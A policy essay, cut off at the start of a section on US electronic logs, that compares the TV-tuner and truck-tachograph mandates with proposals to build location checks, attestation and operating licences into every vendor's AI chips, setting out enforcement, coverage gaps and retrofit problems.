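# Hardware features imposed on whole industries, and what they show about binding every AI chip vendor

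## What a hardware mandate is, and why AI chips have raised the question

A hardware mandate is a binding requirement that every product of a certain kind include a given feature or capability. Governments have required tuners in television sets, recorders in trucks, wiretap interfaces in telephone networks and emergency call systems in cars. Private bodies have imposed similar requirements. A company that controls a technology other makers need can refuse it to anyone who leaves a feature out, which may affect a manufacturer much as a law would. In recent years researchers and legislators have proposed a hardware mandate for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The proposed features would let an outsider check where a chip is or what software it is running, and some versions would stop the chip from working without permission. Several companies in several countries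 design such chips, so much of a mandate's effect would depend on whether it could bind all of them.

### The parts of a mandate

Describing a hardware mandate requires knowing whom it binds, which products it covers, what feature it requires, where a product without the feature gets stopped, and who checks. For example, a country might require a seat belt at every seat of every new car.

A mandate usually binds the manufacturer, but it can bind importers or sellers instead, which helps when the factory is beyond the reach of the country's courts. It covers only the products that fit its legal or contractual definition, so a poorly drawn definition leaves loopholes. If a seat-belt rule applies to cars and a camper van does not legally count as one, someone will sell camper vans without belts. For AI chips, the definition is usually based on performance. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees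 Part III*, a study of chip features as a tool of international security, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think this approach is workable though never perfect. They cite US export rules, which, after officials tightened the thresholds, covered the relevant chips well enough that buyers gave up legal workarounds and turned to smuggling.

The enforcement point is the step at which a non-compliant product is stopped, such as import, first sale, registration, licensing or export. Registration works well for cars because nobody can lawfully drive one without number plates. Toasters have no comparable step, so inspectors have to look for non-compliant ones in shops. Export is an odd enforcement point because it covers only the units that leave the country, not identical ones that stay.

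A product can be checked before or after it is sold. Under type approval, officials certify a design before the maker may sell or register any unit of it, as they do for cars in Europe. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rule, with no prior outside test. Type approval finds faults early but takes time and needs a competent test authority. Self-certification is quick, but its reliability depends on the inspections and penalties that back it up. AI chips add a difficulty because the check often concerns where a chip is years after its sale. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, names three parties who could do this checking: the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency for export controls; the exporting company; or an independent auditor accredited by BIS. No such accreditation system exists yet, and BIS is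 short of money and modern equipment.

The required feature can also take two forms. A performance standard sets the result, such as the force a seat belt must hold, and leaves the method open. A design standard prescribes the method, down to the webbing and the buckle. Makers tend to prefer the freedom of a performance standard, but somebody must then be able to measure the result, which for a security feature is resistance to attacks that have not happened yet. Regulators often compromise by offering a safe harbour, a published technical standard that counts as compliance for any maker who follows it. The Chip Security Act, a bill now before the US Congress, is closer to a performance standard in the version that Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). It would require a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether a chip has been diverted, which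 could be software, firmware, hardware or on-site audits.

Finally, a mandate can rest on public law or on a private licence. A private mandate needs a gatekeeper, a body whose permission makers need to sell a useful product, such as a licensing company or the vendor of an operating system. A gatekeeper can act without a legislature, and its contracts can easily apply across borders, but it can bind only the makers who need what it controls. A statute covers everyone who sells in the country, whether or not they need anything from the government, but has no force outside it.

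### Installation, use and effect

Installation, use and effect are separate outcomes, and a hardware mandate acts directly only on installation. Car makers can fit a belt to every seat, but drivers may not wear them. Even if drivers do, the death rate may not fall if the belts are badly made or if people drive faster because they feel safer. Installation is also by far the easiest outcome to count, which is why official claims of success are so often claims about units shipped.

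Whether a feature gets used depends on who has to act. Some features run whenever the product runs, while others work only if the owner switches them on, a network operator connects them, or an official asks for the data. Achieving the mandate's intended effect is harder still, because the people whose conduct it is meant to change have the most reason to defeat the feature, and because the installed base (all units in use) includes products made before the mandate. If a product lasts ten years and makers sell the same number each year, half the units in use will still lack the feature five years after the mandate takes effect, even if every maker complies.

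For AI chips, some advocates deliberately separate installing a feature from using it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early and detailed case for building governance features into chips. Its *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends working towards features in all export-controlled data-centre AI chips and adds that, once mandated, they "need not be used immediately". The reasoning is that new hardware takes years to reach the market and a danger might arrive sooner, so the capability should already be in place. This makes engineering sense, but it asks buyers to accept a dormant control without knowing who will activate it or why.

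### AI accelerators and the features proposed for them

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to train and run AI models, which mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers. An accelerator handles thousands of these operations at a time, while an ordinary processor handles a few. The best-known accelerators are Google's TPU and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, chips first made for video games). Developers wire accelerators together with very fast links. By 2025, they typically used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a leading model, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers.

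The same researchers give three reasons why chips attract regulators. A chip is a physical object that only one party can have at a time, while anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule could cover them and leave nearly all other electronics alone. The supply chain is also narrow, with the Taiwanese company TSMC dominating fabrication and Nvidia dominating design.

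Officials have no way to track AI chips after they are sold. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China, but smugglers get them there anyway. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from the schemes that investigators uncovered.

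The proposed answer is a hardware-enabled mechanism, a security or governance function built into a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip). Definitions differ slightly. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) uses the term for secure components embedded in AI chips or related hardware. O'Gara and colleagues also include mechanisms that need only a firmware or driver update, which draws on security features already present. The difference matters because an update can reach chips that customers already own.

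Much of the rest depends on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it is running. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a standard architecture for attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, which distinguishes an attester, a verifier and a relying party. For an exported chip, the attester would be the chip, the verifier might be a server run by its manufacturer, and the relying party would be the agency that acts on the result. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes how Nvidia's H100 already supports attestation for commercial customers. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into the chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. It can then issue a signed report, which software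 on a separate trusted processor verifies. The report can be trusted only as long as nobody can extract the keys.

Location verification covers any method of checking that an exported chip is where its owner says it is. Sending an inspector counts. The version that needs the chip's cooperation works by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random challenge; the chip signs it and sends it back; the server checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, so if the round trip took *t* seconds the chip can be no further away than

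distance ≤ (300,000 km/s × *t*) / 2

or 150 kilometres for each millisecond. A reply within four milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres of the server. From Singapore, that rules out mainland China. The inference runs in one direction only. Congested networks and roundabout cables slow signals down, so a late reply does not prove that the chip has moved. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could simply assume the worst when the timing cannot exclude a forbidden location, though that choice would put some honest owners under suspicion.

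Checking a chip's location with timed signals looks cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers, and considers the software version achievable in the near term. The Georgetown researchers compared five kinds of location check, from mailed-in chips to video tours, and judged that only physical inspection and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough to rely on. Timed signals were the more cost-effective of the two. However, Avellar points out that they offer limited visibility while chips are being shipped or warehoused.

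An operating licence goes further, because it can stop the chip. O'Gara and colleagues call the idea offline licensing and divide it into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence is a digital file that permits a set amount of computation. It contains an issuer's signature that the chip can check, the number of the one chip it is for, and a serial number that prevents reuse. The meter counts the computation done. When the allowance runs out, the throttle slows the chip or shuts it down until the owner obtains another licence. In one design that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal speed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip, so that disabling a few would achieve nothing. Ansari says that 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but that such off-switches still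 need research and development.

Daniel Castro objects in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* that users at home and abroad would fear the US government could shut down their computing clusters, and that American officials would be outraged if a foreign state tried the same. CNAS replies in effect that a licence which runs down predictably is different from remote shutdown at will. That distinction holds at least until the licence expires. The issuer can then refuse to renew it, so a foreign buyer has good reason to care who the issuer is.

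Advocates answer doubts about feasibility by pointing to devices already in use. Both CNAS reports note that the iPhone's hardware blocks unauthorised applications, that Google remotely checks the chips in its own data centres for tampering, and that many video games use the trusted platform module, a security chip in PCs that Windows 11 also requires, to stop cheating. These examples show that the building blocks exist, but some are closer to the proposal than others. Google checks machines that it owns and guards, whereas a smuggled accelerator belongs to the person the feature is meant to constrain, who can take it apart at leisure. CNAS concedes that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with the hardware in hand. The iPhone is a closer match because its restriction binds the owner, but a single company chose to build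 it, so it tells us little about getting a feature into every competitor's product.

### Why partial coverage matters

If Nvidia had to put an operating licence in its chips and a rival did not, buyers who disliked the feature could switch to the rival. Some would be the people the rule was aimed at, and losing them would make the rule less effective. Others would be honest customers who did not want a foreign government's lock on their equipment, and the lost sales would give Nvidia a strong motive to fight the rule. If every vendor had the same obligation, none could win customers by leaving the feature out, and compliance would become an ordinary cost of doing business.

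American industry bodies argue this forcefully. DQI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* sets out the Information Technology Industry Council's (ITI) case that a government tracking mandate would push countries that should be core customers of US suppliers "toward alternatives". In testimony to the House of Representatives for ITI, Oxman (2026) cited a report that the Chinese company Huawei was looking for AI chip customers in the Middle East and Southeast Asia. ITI has an interest in this forecast because its members would have to comply with the mandate, and the forecast depends on Huawei having enough good chips to sell. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, instead expects that location checks would allow American companies to export more and that buyers would choose US chips over inferior Chinese ones. Both could be right about different features, since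 a buyer may accept a timed signal to get the best chips but still object to a licence that US officials can decline to renew.

Few governments would have to agree to a mandate, according to CNAS, because a small number of allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. That argument is persuasive for those chips, but a customer who wants to avoid a feature may settle for a slower one. Aarne and Petrie also observe that nothing built into the regulated chips could stop a country with its own chip industry from making others without the feature. Meanwhile, more firms in allied countries are developing chips. O'Gara and colleagues mention projects at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, and warn against fitting a mechanism too closely to today's dominant designs.

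How much a gap in coverage matters depends on the rule's purpose. Aarne and Petrie distinguish comprehensive deployment, in which every chip above a performance threshold carries the feature, from targeted deployment to particular users or uses. A rule meant to check whether Nvidia's exports have stayed where they were sent does not need to cover Huawei's chips, but a large stock of uncovered chips could defeat a rule meant to limit how anyone in the world trains powerful models. Aarne and Petrie add that most real policy goals need at least some assurance that everyone relevant is complying.

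Part of that uncovered stock is already in data centres. Manufacturers are making more and more chips without these mechanisms, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that each year of delay adds to the stock. Aarne and Petrie would start with a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records, and then recall and retrofit what they could. Firmware updates could reach some of the rest, but they cannot add a feature that needs new circuitry. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that such hardware would take years to design and manufacture, and that new accelerators would take longer still to replace the old ones.

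## Television tuners, from the All-Channel Receiver Act of 1962 to digital television

Households replaced television sets just as slowly in the 1960s. In 1963 only 7.3% of American homes with television had a set that could receive the newer ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels, and many UHF stations were failing for lack of viewers. The All-Channel Receiver Act of 1962 let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses broadcasters, require a UHF tuner in every new set. Forty years later the FCC relied on the same Act to require digital tuners, and in 2026 it is considering a third mandate. Each time, broadcasters have wanted viewers, and set makers have objected to paying for the tuners needed to reach them.

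### Why UHF stations had no audience

The FCC created the problem in 1952, when it added 70 UHF channels to the 12 very-high-frequency (VHF) channels then in use. *The Impact of UHF Promotion*, a critical assessment of the Act published in 1970 by the economist Webbink, reports that the plan made room for 2,002 stations and put 1,433 of them on UHF. But most sets could receive only VHF. Viewers would not pay extra for a UHF tuner when there was little to watch, and advertisers would not pay for viewers who could not tune in. The national networks preferred VHF affiliates, which had bigger audiences. Between 1954 and 1960, the number of commercial UHF stations fell from 121 to 75, while VHF stations rose from 233 to 440. A manufacturer that added a UHF tuner when its competitors did not would only have made its sets more expensive. By 1959, fewer than a tenth of the sets sold could receive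 UHF.

The FCC first tried to move stations so that some cities would have only UHF and others only VHF, a policy it called deintermixture. Viewers in a UHF city would then need a new set or a converter to watch television. The FCC was already testing this in several communities, and one commissioner, Robert E. Lee, wanted to move every station in the country to UHF. VHF station owners would have had to scrap their transmitters and antennas, and viewers feared losing stations as well as paying for converters. Their representatives in Congress took up the complaints.

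For VHF broadcasters, a tuner mandate was cheaper than deintermixture, because set makers and their customers would pay for it. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1962) reported that Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, told a House committee he wanted the tuner bill to include a ban on deintermixture but would settle for a moratorium, because "a compromise is better than nothing". The FCC agreed to suspend its tests once the bill became law.

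Set makers were less willing to accept a requirement. Electronic Design records that in 1960 FCC engineers thought an all-channel tuner might add no more than $10 to the price of a set, while a broadcasters' engineer expected at least $25. The Electronic Industries Association continued to oppose any requirement. Its members had less to fear from deintermixture, since viewers forced onto UHF would have needed new equipment. When the makers could not stop the mandate, they worked to narrow and delay it. Television Digest (1962) reported that they told the FCC that starting a year earlier than planned would require a "crash program" costing each maker up to $4.5 million. The FCC set the start date at 30 April 1964.

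### The statute and the spread of the tuner

The Act added two provisions to federal communications law. Section 303(s) lets the FCC require that television sets "be capable of adequately receiving all frequencies allocated by the Commission to television broadcasting". Section 330(a) bans importing non-compliant sets, or shipping them between states, for sale to the public.

The FCC enforced the ban at import and interstate shipment, so it did not have to license factories or visit homes, and a Japanese manufacturer faced the same rule as one in Chicago. The ban did not cover sets made and sold within a single state, but few manufacturers could have survived on sales in one state. Congress used a similar ban in 1996 for the V-chip, which lets parents block programmes.

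Getting UHF tuners into all new sets was easier than getting them into all homes. The share of television homes with at least one UHF set was 9.6% in 1964, 27.6% in 1966, 42.1% in 1967 and 54.9% in 1969. Five years after the mandate took effect, nearly half of homes still had no UHF set. Even these figures overstate adoption, because a home with one new set and two old ones counts as equipped. In 1970 Webbink was still waiting for the share to approach 100%. RBR's *CTA Fighting Plan For Mandatory NEXTGEN TV Tuners* dates the full success of UHF to about a decade after the rule and attributes it partly to cable distribution and better programming.

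The stations responded slowly too. Sponsor (1964), an advertising trade magazine, found no rush of applications as the rule took effect, and only one UHF station had opened so far that year. Commercial UHF stations then more than doubled, from 88 in 1964 to 182 in 1970. However, VHF channels were also running out. By January 1970 broadcasters were using 508 of the 551 commercial VHF assignments, so anyone who wanted a new station often had to take a UHF channel, whether or not viewers' sets could receive it.

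Webbink concluded that the Act had largely failed. Only 44.9% of UHF stations reported a profit in 1968, against 57.3% in 1962, but this is weak evidence because so many stations were new. The cost is stronger evidence. At a minimum of $10 a set, buyers paid about $550 million for UHF tuners between 1964 and 1968, or $6 million for each of the 91 stations added, while a small black-and-white station cost about $300,000 to build. The total is slightly too high because up to a tenth of buyers would have chosen the tuners anyway, but subsidizing stations directly would still have been far cheaper. However, a subsidy could not have given those stations viewers with sets able to receive them.

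### Tuners that met the letter of the rule

The FCC's chairman, Newton Minow, had foreseen that manufacturers might comply as cheaply as possible. The original bill allowed the FCC to set "minimum performance standards" for receivers. An RCA witness objected that this could lead to regulation of the whole set, and a House committee cut the phrase, leaving only a duty to make sets "capable of receiving" every channel. In May 1962 Minow warned the Senate that a few manufacturers might fit "a mere token UHF receiver component" to undercut more conscientious rivals. The Senate then required sets to be capable of "adequately receiving" every channel. In return, Minow promised that the FCC would regulate only two characteristics of the tuner and would ask for average performance, not the best possible.

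This history comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Electronic Industries Association Consumer Electronics Group v. Federal Communications Commission* (1980), a federal appeals court decision on how good a UHF tuner had to be. The dispute was about noise, the "snow" that a tuner's own circuits add to the picture. Engineers measure it in decibels (dB):

noise figure = 10 × log₁₀ (total noise at the output / noise at the output due to the antenna alone)

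The FCC's first rule allowed UHF tuners a noise figure of up to 18 dB, so total noise could be 63 times the noise from the antenna alone. VHF tuners had noise figures of 6 to 8 dB, or roughly four to six times the antenna noise. In the late 1970s, UHF tuners still averaged 14 to 18 dB. The FCC found that UHF tuners had not kept up with sixteen years of progress in electronics, and a group of UHF broadcasters blamed American manufacturers for competing on price instead of tuner performance.

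UHF was also harder to tune. VHF dials clicked into place at each channel, while many UHF dials turned continuously, like a radio's. In 1970 the FCC required click-stops for UHF as well, and in 1976 it required a UHF antenna on any set that came with a VHF one. *TV broadcast receivers* (2006), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires UHF tuning to take "approximately the same expenditure of time and effort" as VHF. A set with fixed positions for VHF channels needs at least six for UHF, and the UHF controls must be comparable to the VHF controls in size, location and legibility. The FCC applied such rules even to small production runs. In the FCC's *In Re Petition by Advent Corporation* (1973), a Massachusetts company had to ask for a waiver to put a continuous UHF dial on at most 1,000 sets.

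Better dials may not have mattered much. A 1981 FCC study, *UHF viewing and television channel selector type*, analysed viewing on more than 3,800 sets and found no systematic link between the type of channel selector and how much UHF people watched. Noise in the set may have mattered more. The FCC estimated that cutting a set's noise figure by 6 dB would lead the average viewer to rate the picture one grade higher, for instance "passable" instead of "marginal", an improvement that would otherwise require the station to quadruple its power.

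In 1978 the FCC lowered the limit to 14 dB for new models from October 1979, and to 12 dB for new models from October 1982. Its own engineers doubted that every set off a production line could reach 12 dB without becoming worse at rejecting other stations' signals. The FCC's chairman, Charles Ferris, admitted that the commissioners were relying on "elements of faith rather than fact". The D.C. Circuit struck down the 12 dB limit, holding that the Act let the FCC require only what existing technology could achieve. Judge Patricia Wald dissented, noting that some American sets already met the limit and some European models routinely did. She also thought the ruling left improvement to the industry's discretion.

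Later events supported Wald. In *UHF Noise Figure* (1982), FCC commissioner Quello said that manufacturers had since shown 12 dB to be well within the state of the art. Yet the limit in the 2006 rules was still 14 dB. The promise to demand only adequate performance was a concession that had helped get the Act through Congress, but it made it hard to demand more once every set had the tuner. In 1978, fourteen years after the mandate took effect, a Senate committee found that UHF "remains sorely disadvantaged".

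### The digital tuner order of 2002

Digital television brought back the circular problem of the 1950s. By 1997 the FCC had adopted a digital broadcasting standard and planned to end analogue broadcasts by the end of 2006, which would free radio spectrum for other uses. Congress put the date into law, but required extensions in any market where 15% or more of television households could not receive digital programmes. The FCC expected people to buy digital tuners without a mandate. In 2001 Americans bought about 200,000 of them, enough for 0.2% of television households.

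In August 2002 the FCC therefore ordered makers to put digital tuners in nearly all new sets by 2007. TV Tech's *FCC Mandates DTV Tuners* quotes Commissioner Michael Copps: "Now is logjam-breaking time." The order started with the largest sets, whose prices could best absorb the cost, and initially covered only half of each maker's units.

| Product | Original schedule | Final schedule |
|---|---|---|
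| Screens of 36 inches or more | 50% by July 2004, all by July 2005 | Unchanged |
| Screens of 25 to under 36 inches | 50% by July 2005, all by July 2006 | 50% by July 2005, all by March 2006 |
| Smaller screens, from 13 inches | All by July 2007 | All by March 2007 |
| Video recorders and similar devices with tuners | All by July 2007 | All by March 2007 |

The FCC moved its deadlines earlier, which is unusual when an industry dislikes them. After makers and retailers petitioned over the middle size group in November 2004, the FCC kept the interim 50% requirement but advanced the date for full compliance. The FCC (2005) then advanced the final date so that fewer people would buy new sets that could not receive digital broadcasts. The smallest screens stayed exempt.

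The two sides roughly agreed on the initial cost but disagreed about how it would change. A digital tuner also needed a decoder, processing capacity and memory, and the FCC (2002) accepted that it would at first add about $200, perhaps more, to the price of a set. The Consumer Electronics Association (CEA), the makers' trade body, said the cost would not fall for the foreseeable future. Consultants for the broadcasters predicted $16 by 2007, while three manufacturers predicted $50 to $75. The FCC set aside both extremes, adopted the three manufacturers' range and called that cost acceptable.

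CEA sued and lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Consumer Electronics Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2003). It argued that Congress had only UHF in mind in 1962. Judge John Roberts, now Chief Justice, answered for the court that Congress had written "all frequencies", and that broad wording applies even to cases its drafters did not foresee. CEA also argued that shops already stocked plenty of digital tuners. The court replied that the obstacle was the public's reluctance to buy them, which higher production and lower prices might overcome.

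CEA's best argument was that many of the 85% of households with cable or satellite service would pay for a tuner they would never use. The court did not deny this, but held that the Act is based on the premise that the FCC may make consumers pay for features they do not want, and that the agency may shift costs from one group of viewers to another. The court called the FCC's analysis of the cost estimates "hardly a model of thorough consideration" but found it adequate, partly because CEA had offered no evidence for its own figure.

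The court also pointed out that makers could lawfully sell monitors, which are screens with no broadcast tuner, to households with cable or satellite, because the Act covers only equipment that can receive broadcasts. A maker could not keep the old analogue tuner and leave out the digital one, so the only way to avoid the requirement was to give up broadcast reception. This was fairly harmless, because people who gave up broadcast reception did not need the tuner.

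The mandate put digital tuners in new sets, but it took full effect too late for those sets to replace all the old ones before analogue broadcasting ended. Full-power stations did not stop broadcasting in analogue until June 2009, more than two years after the last tuner deadline, and the government still had to subsidise converter boxes for older sets. The digital rule was also looser than the UHF rules had become, since it required only "useable picture and sound" and exempted digital reception from the noise limit.

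### The ATSC 3.0 and AM radio debates in 2026

In February 2025 the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) asked the FCC to make full-power stations switch to ATSC 3.0, a newer digital standard sold as NextGen TV that the tuners of the 2000s cannot receive. Under the proposal, the old standard, ATSC 1.0, would end in 2028 in the 55 largest markets and in 2030 elsewhere. The FCC is also considering requiring an ATSC 3.0 tuner in all new sets. The makers' association, now called the Consumer Technology Association, opposes that requirement. Its head, Gary Shapiro, also led the fight against the 2002 order.

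In *LPTV Advocates Continue to Push for Voluntary 1.0 Shutdown*, Butts (2026) reported in November that the FCC had still not decided and that NAB's dates were very unlikely to be met. Broadcasters are also divided. An association of low-power stations, which number about 1,760 nationwide, wants each station to choose its own standard, and some would prefer a form of 5G broadcasting. If stations are allowed to make these choices, a set with only an ATSC 3.0 tuner will miss some local channels.

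The 2003 ruling gives the FCC a good argument that it has the power to require the new tuner. The judges relied partly on *Chevron* deference to agencies, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, but they also thought the Act's text was clear. A tuner requirement is also closer to the Act's wording than the control over copying that the same court denied the FCC in *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2005).

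The AM Radio for Every Vehicle Act would require carmakers to keep AM radio, and those that have dropped it to bring it back, though carmakers dispute that AM still matters (Hughes, *Baseball Fans Rejoice, AM Radio For Every Vehicle Act Passes House*, 2026). The House of Representatives passed the bill by voice vote on 15 September 2026. Supporters say AM carries emergency information when mobile phones and the internet fail, while critics object to government mandates for carmakers (WJR, *House Passes Bill to Keep AM Radio in Every Vehicle*, 2026). The bill then went to the Senate with little time left before the midterm elections (Coats, *Radio Celebrates as House Passes AM For Every Vehicle Act*, 2026).

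AM stations already have listeners, so the bill's supporters cannot claim that a mandate is needed to create an audience. Their case depends on how many drivers would turn to AM in an emergency and how well the radio would work. Electric motors interfere with AM reception, and a carmaker that did not want to include the radio would have little reason to spend money on shielding it.

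## Recording devices in trucks, from the 1970 tachograph rule to smart tachographs and electronic logs

A tachograph records when a truck is moving and what its driver is doing. European law has required tachographs since the 1970s, and the United States has required a simpler monitor, the electronic logging device (ELD), since 2017. Both are used to enforce limits on drivers' hours, and both are installed in vehicles owned by the people they monitor. A haulage company may have a lot to gain from disabling a tachograph, whereas a television owner gains nothing from disabling the tuner.

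### What a tachograph records

The European Community limited drivers' hours in 1969 to make roads safer, improve working conditions and stop firms from undercutting each other with longer shifts. At first drivers recorded their own hours in a control book. Neither a driver nor an employer had much reason to write down an illegal shift. A firm that ignored the limits could underprice one that kept them, because staff costs make up 30–40% of a transport firm's operating costs, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011).

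The Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC) No 1463/70* (1970) replaced the driver's logbook with a recording device. The device had to record distance, speed, driving time, other work, and breaks and rest as a continuous trace on a paper sheet, and mark the sheet whenever someone opened the case. It could measure movement but could not detect whether the driver of a parked truck was asleep or loading pallets, so the driver had to set a switch. Later devices have also relied on drivers for this.

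The mandate covered vehicles already in use. New vehicles, and any vehicle carrying dangerous goods, needed a tachograph from January 1975. Most others had until 1978, or until 1980 if they already had a recorder with national approval. Makers applied to one member state for type approval, and every other member state then had to accept the device. Only approved workshops could install or repair a tachograph, and each workshop put its own registered mark on the seals. The Council allowed several years because makers still had to develop the equipment and governments had to set up the workshop network.

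### Britain's refusal

Britain accepted the Regulation when it joined the Community in 1973, but it let hauliers decide whether to use a tachograph. Drivers' unions strongly opposed compulsion. The European Commission took the government to the European Court of Justice and won in February 1979 (*Commission v United Kingdom*). The Court held that a member state could not apply only the parts of a regulation it liked, and that practical difficulties, in this case the prospect of strikes, were no excuse.

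The trade magazine Commercial Motor reported that employers were becoming more willing to accept tachographs, but a union leader promised an all-out strike if the government ordered drivers to use them. According to Hansard (1979), the record of Parliament, the transport secretary, William Rodgers, reluctantly accepted the ruling. When an MP asked a week later what sanctions a country would face for ignoring it, Rodgers's full answer in Hansard was "There are no formal sanctions." The Court did not gain the power to fine member states until 1993.

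Britain complied anyway in December 1979, when a new government made *The Passenger and Goods Vehicles (Recording Equipment) Regulations 1979* (1979). The Community could write one rule for every truck, but each country registered and inspected its own, so the rule had little practical effect in Britain until British officials were willing to enforce it.

### How the digital tachograph protects its records

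Vehicles registered from May 2006 had to have a digital tachograph. A motion sensor at the gearbox produces a signal for speed and distance, and a cable carries it to the vehicle unit in the cab, which contains a clock, a memory, a printer and slots for two smart cards. During installation, a workshop pairs the sensor with the unit by establishing shared cryptographic keys between them. The sensor can then prove its identity and encrypt its data, and the unit can reject a substitute sensor.

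The unit stores the record and writes the driver's activities to that driver's card. Companies, workshops and inspectors have their own cards, which give them different powers. For example, a company card lets a firm lock and download its data, while only a workshop card allows calibration. Downloaded files carry a digital signature, which becomes invalid if anyone alters the file.

An inspector in Spain also needs to verify that a signature from a Polish truck is genuine. A European root certification authority therefore certifies each country's keys, and national authorities certify the keys in individual cards and vehicle units. The inspector's equipment can follow this chain back to the root. The chain is much like the attestation already built into some AI accelerators, except that the root belongs to a public authority instead of the manufacturer. The European Ombudsman describes a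 second system, Tachonet, through which countries check that a driver does not hold more than one card.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), which contains the current rules, requires three certificates for each tachograph design before makers can sell it. A recognised certification body examines its security, the type-approval authority examines its functions, and a single laboratory under the Commission checks that it works with other makers' units and cards. Makers must notify the authority before changing the hardware or software. They must also test for new vulnerabilities at least every two years, and the certification body checks that nobody could exploit a known weakness using public knowledge. If a product already on sale fails, the authority can withdraw its approval.

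The rest of the security depends on workshops. Only approved workshops may install, calibrate and seal a tachograph, and they must inspect it at least every two years. Each inspection includes a search for manipulation devices.

### Manipulation of certified devices

These protections made fraud harder but did not end it. The European Commission reported about 300,000 offences involving recording equipment in nine million roadside checks during 2007 and 2008, or roughly 3%. British authorities found fraud or manipulation in 10–20% of their checks. These rates may be higher than the rate for all trucks because officers often choose which trucks to stop, but a roadside check can also miss a well-hidden device. Most trucks still used paper sheets at the time, so the figures are a poor guide to fraud with digital tachographs. The Commission assumed that 2% of all vehicles with tachographs were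 breaking the tachograph rules. That would be 120,000 of the six million vehicles, but the Commission gave the total as 45,000.

European police and inspection bodies told the Commission that about 40% of tachograph fraud involved the misuse of driver cards, such as driving on someone else's. They attributed around 30% of tachograph offences to physical interference with the sensor's signal, and companies openly sold products to do this. Neither method requires breaking the encryption. There was no European minimum standard for the seals meant to reveal interference, and fake seals were for sale online.

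Workshops were another weakness. When governments chose workshops for the digital tachograph, they tried to exclude those with a history of fraud, around 30% of the old network by one estimate. The remaining workshops still depended on transport firms for business, and some were owned by them. Dutch inspectors responded by making surprise visits just after a calibration and asking the workshop to repeat it. Such checks cost money for as long as the device is in service, and an estimate of the hardware's price doesn't include them.

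The encryption also became outdated. The law prescribed particular security mechanisms, as a design standard does, and by 2011 several were weaker than certification required for new equipment. A maker that followed the law exactly therefore risked failing the security test.

Fines for the most serious infringements also varied, from €58.23 in Malta to €5,000 or more in Germany, Ireland, Austria and Cyprus. A haulier could treat a fine as low as Malta's as a small business expense, however reliably the tachograph recorded the infringement.

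### Smart tachographs and the retrofit

New vehicles have needed a smart tachograph since June 2019. It uses satellites to record where the truck is at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. Inspectors had complained that the first digital model recorded only the country where a journey began, which was much less useful than the place names drivers had written on the old paper sheets. Satellite data can also be used to check the motion sensor. A second version, for new vehicles from August 2023, also records border crossings, loading and unloading.

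Inspectors can now read data from a smart tachograph by radio while the truck is moving. The data include signs of trouble such as a recent attempt to breach security, a sensor fault, a power interruption or driving without a valid card. Inspectors use them to decide which trucks to stop. The Regulation forbids automatic fines based on the data, and inspectors must delete the data within three hours unless they suggest manipulation. The tachograph permanently stores only the required position points, not a continuous record of the driver's movements.

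Requiring these features only in new vehicles would have taken too long. About six million vehicles had tachographs at the end of 2010, and buyers registered around 400,000 new commercial vehicles a year. At that rate, replacing the whole fleet would take about 15 years. More than four years after the digital tachograph became compulsory, only about 1.5 million vehicles had one. The European Union (EU) therefore ordered owners to replace working tachographs in trucks that operate outside the country where they are registered.

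| Vehicles | Tachograph required | From |
|---|---|---|
| New vehicles | Digital | May 2006 |
| New vehicles | Smart, first version | June 2019 |
| New vehicles | Smart, second version | August 2023 |
| Vehicles working abroad with an analogue or older digital tachograph | Smart, second version | End of 2024 |
| Vehicles working abroad with a first-version smart tachograph | Smart, second version | August 2025 |
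| Goods vans over 2.5 tonnes in international transport | Smart, second version | July 2026 |

Some owners had to replace a smart tachograph that was only two or three years old. Trucks that stay in their own country were exempt from the retrofit, so old tachographs remain in use. This is a reasonable compromise, because the second version's border records matter most for trucks that cross borders. The hours rules had generally applied only to goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes, which gave firms a reason to send goods abroad in vans just below the limit. The extension to vans closed this gap in coverage.

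### Self-certified logs in the United States

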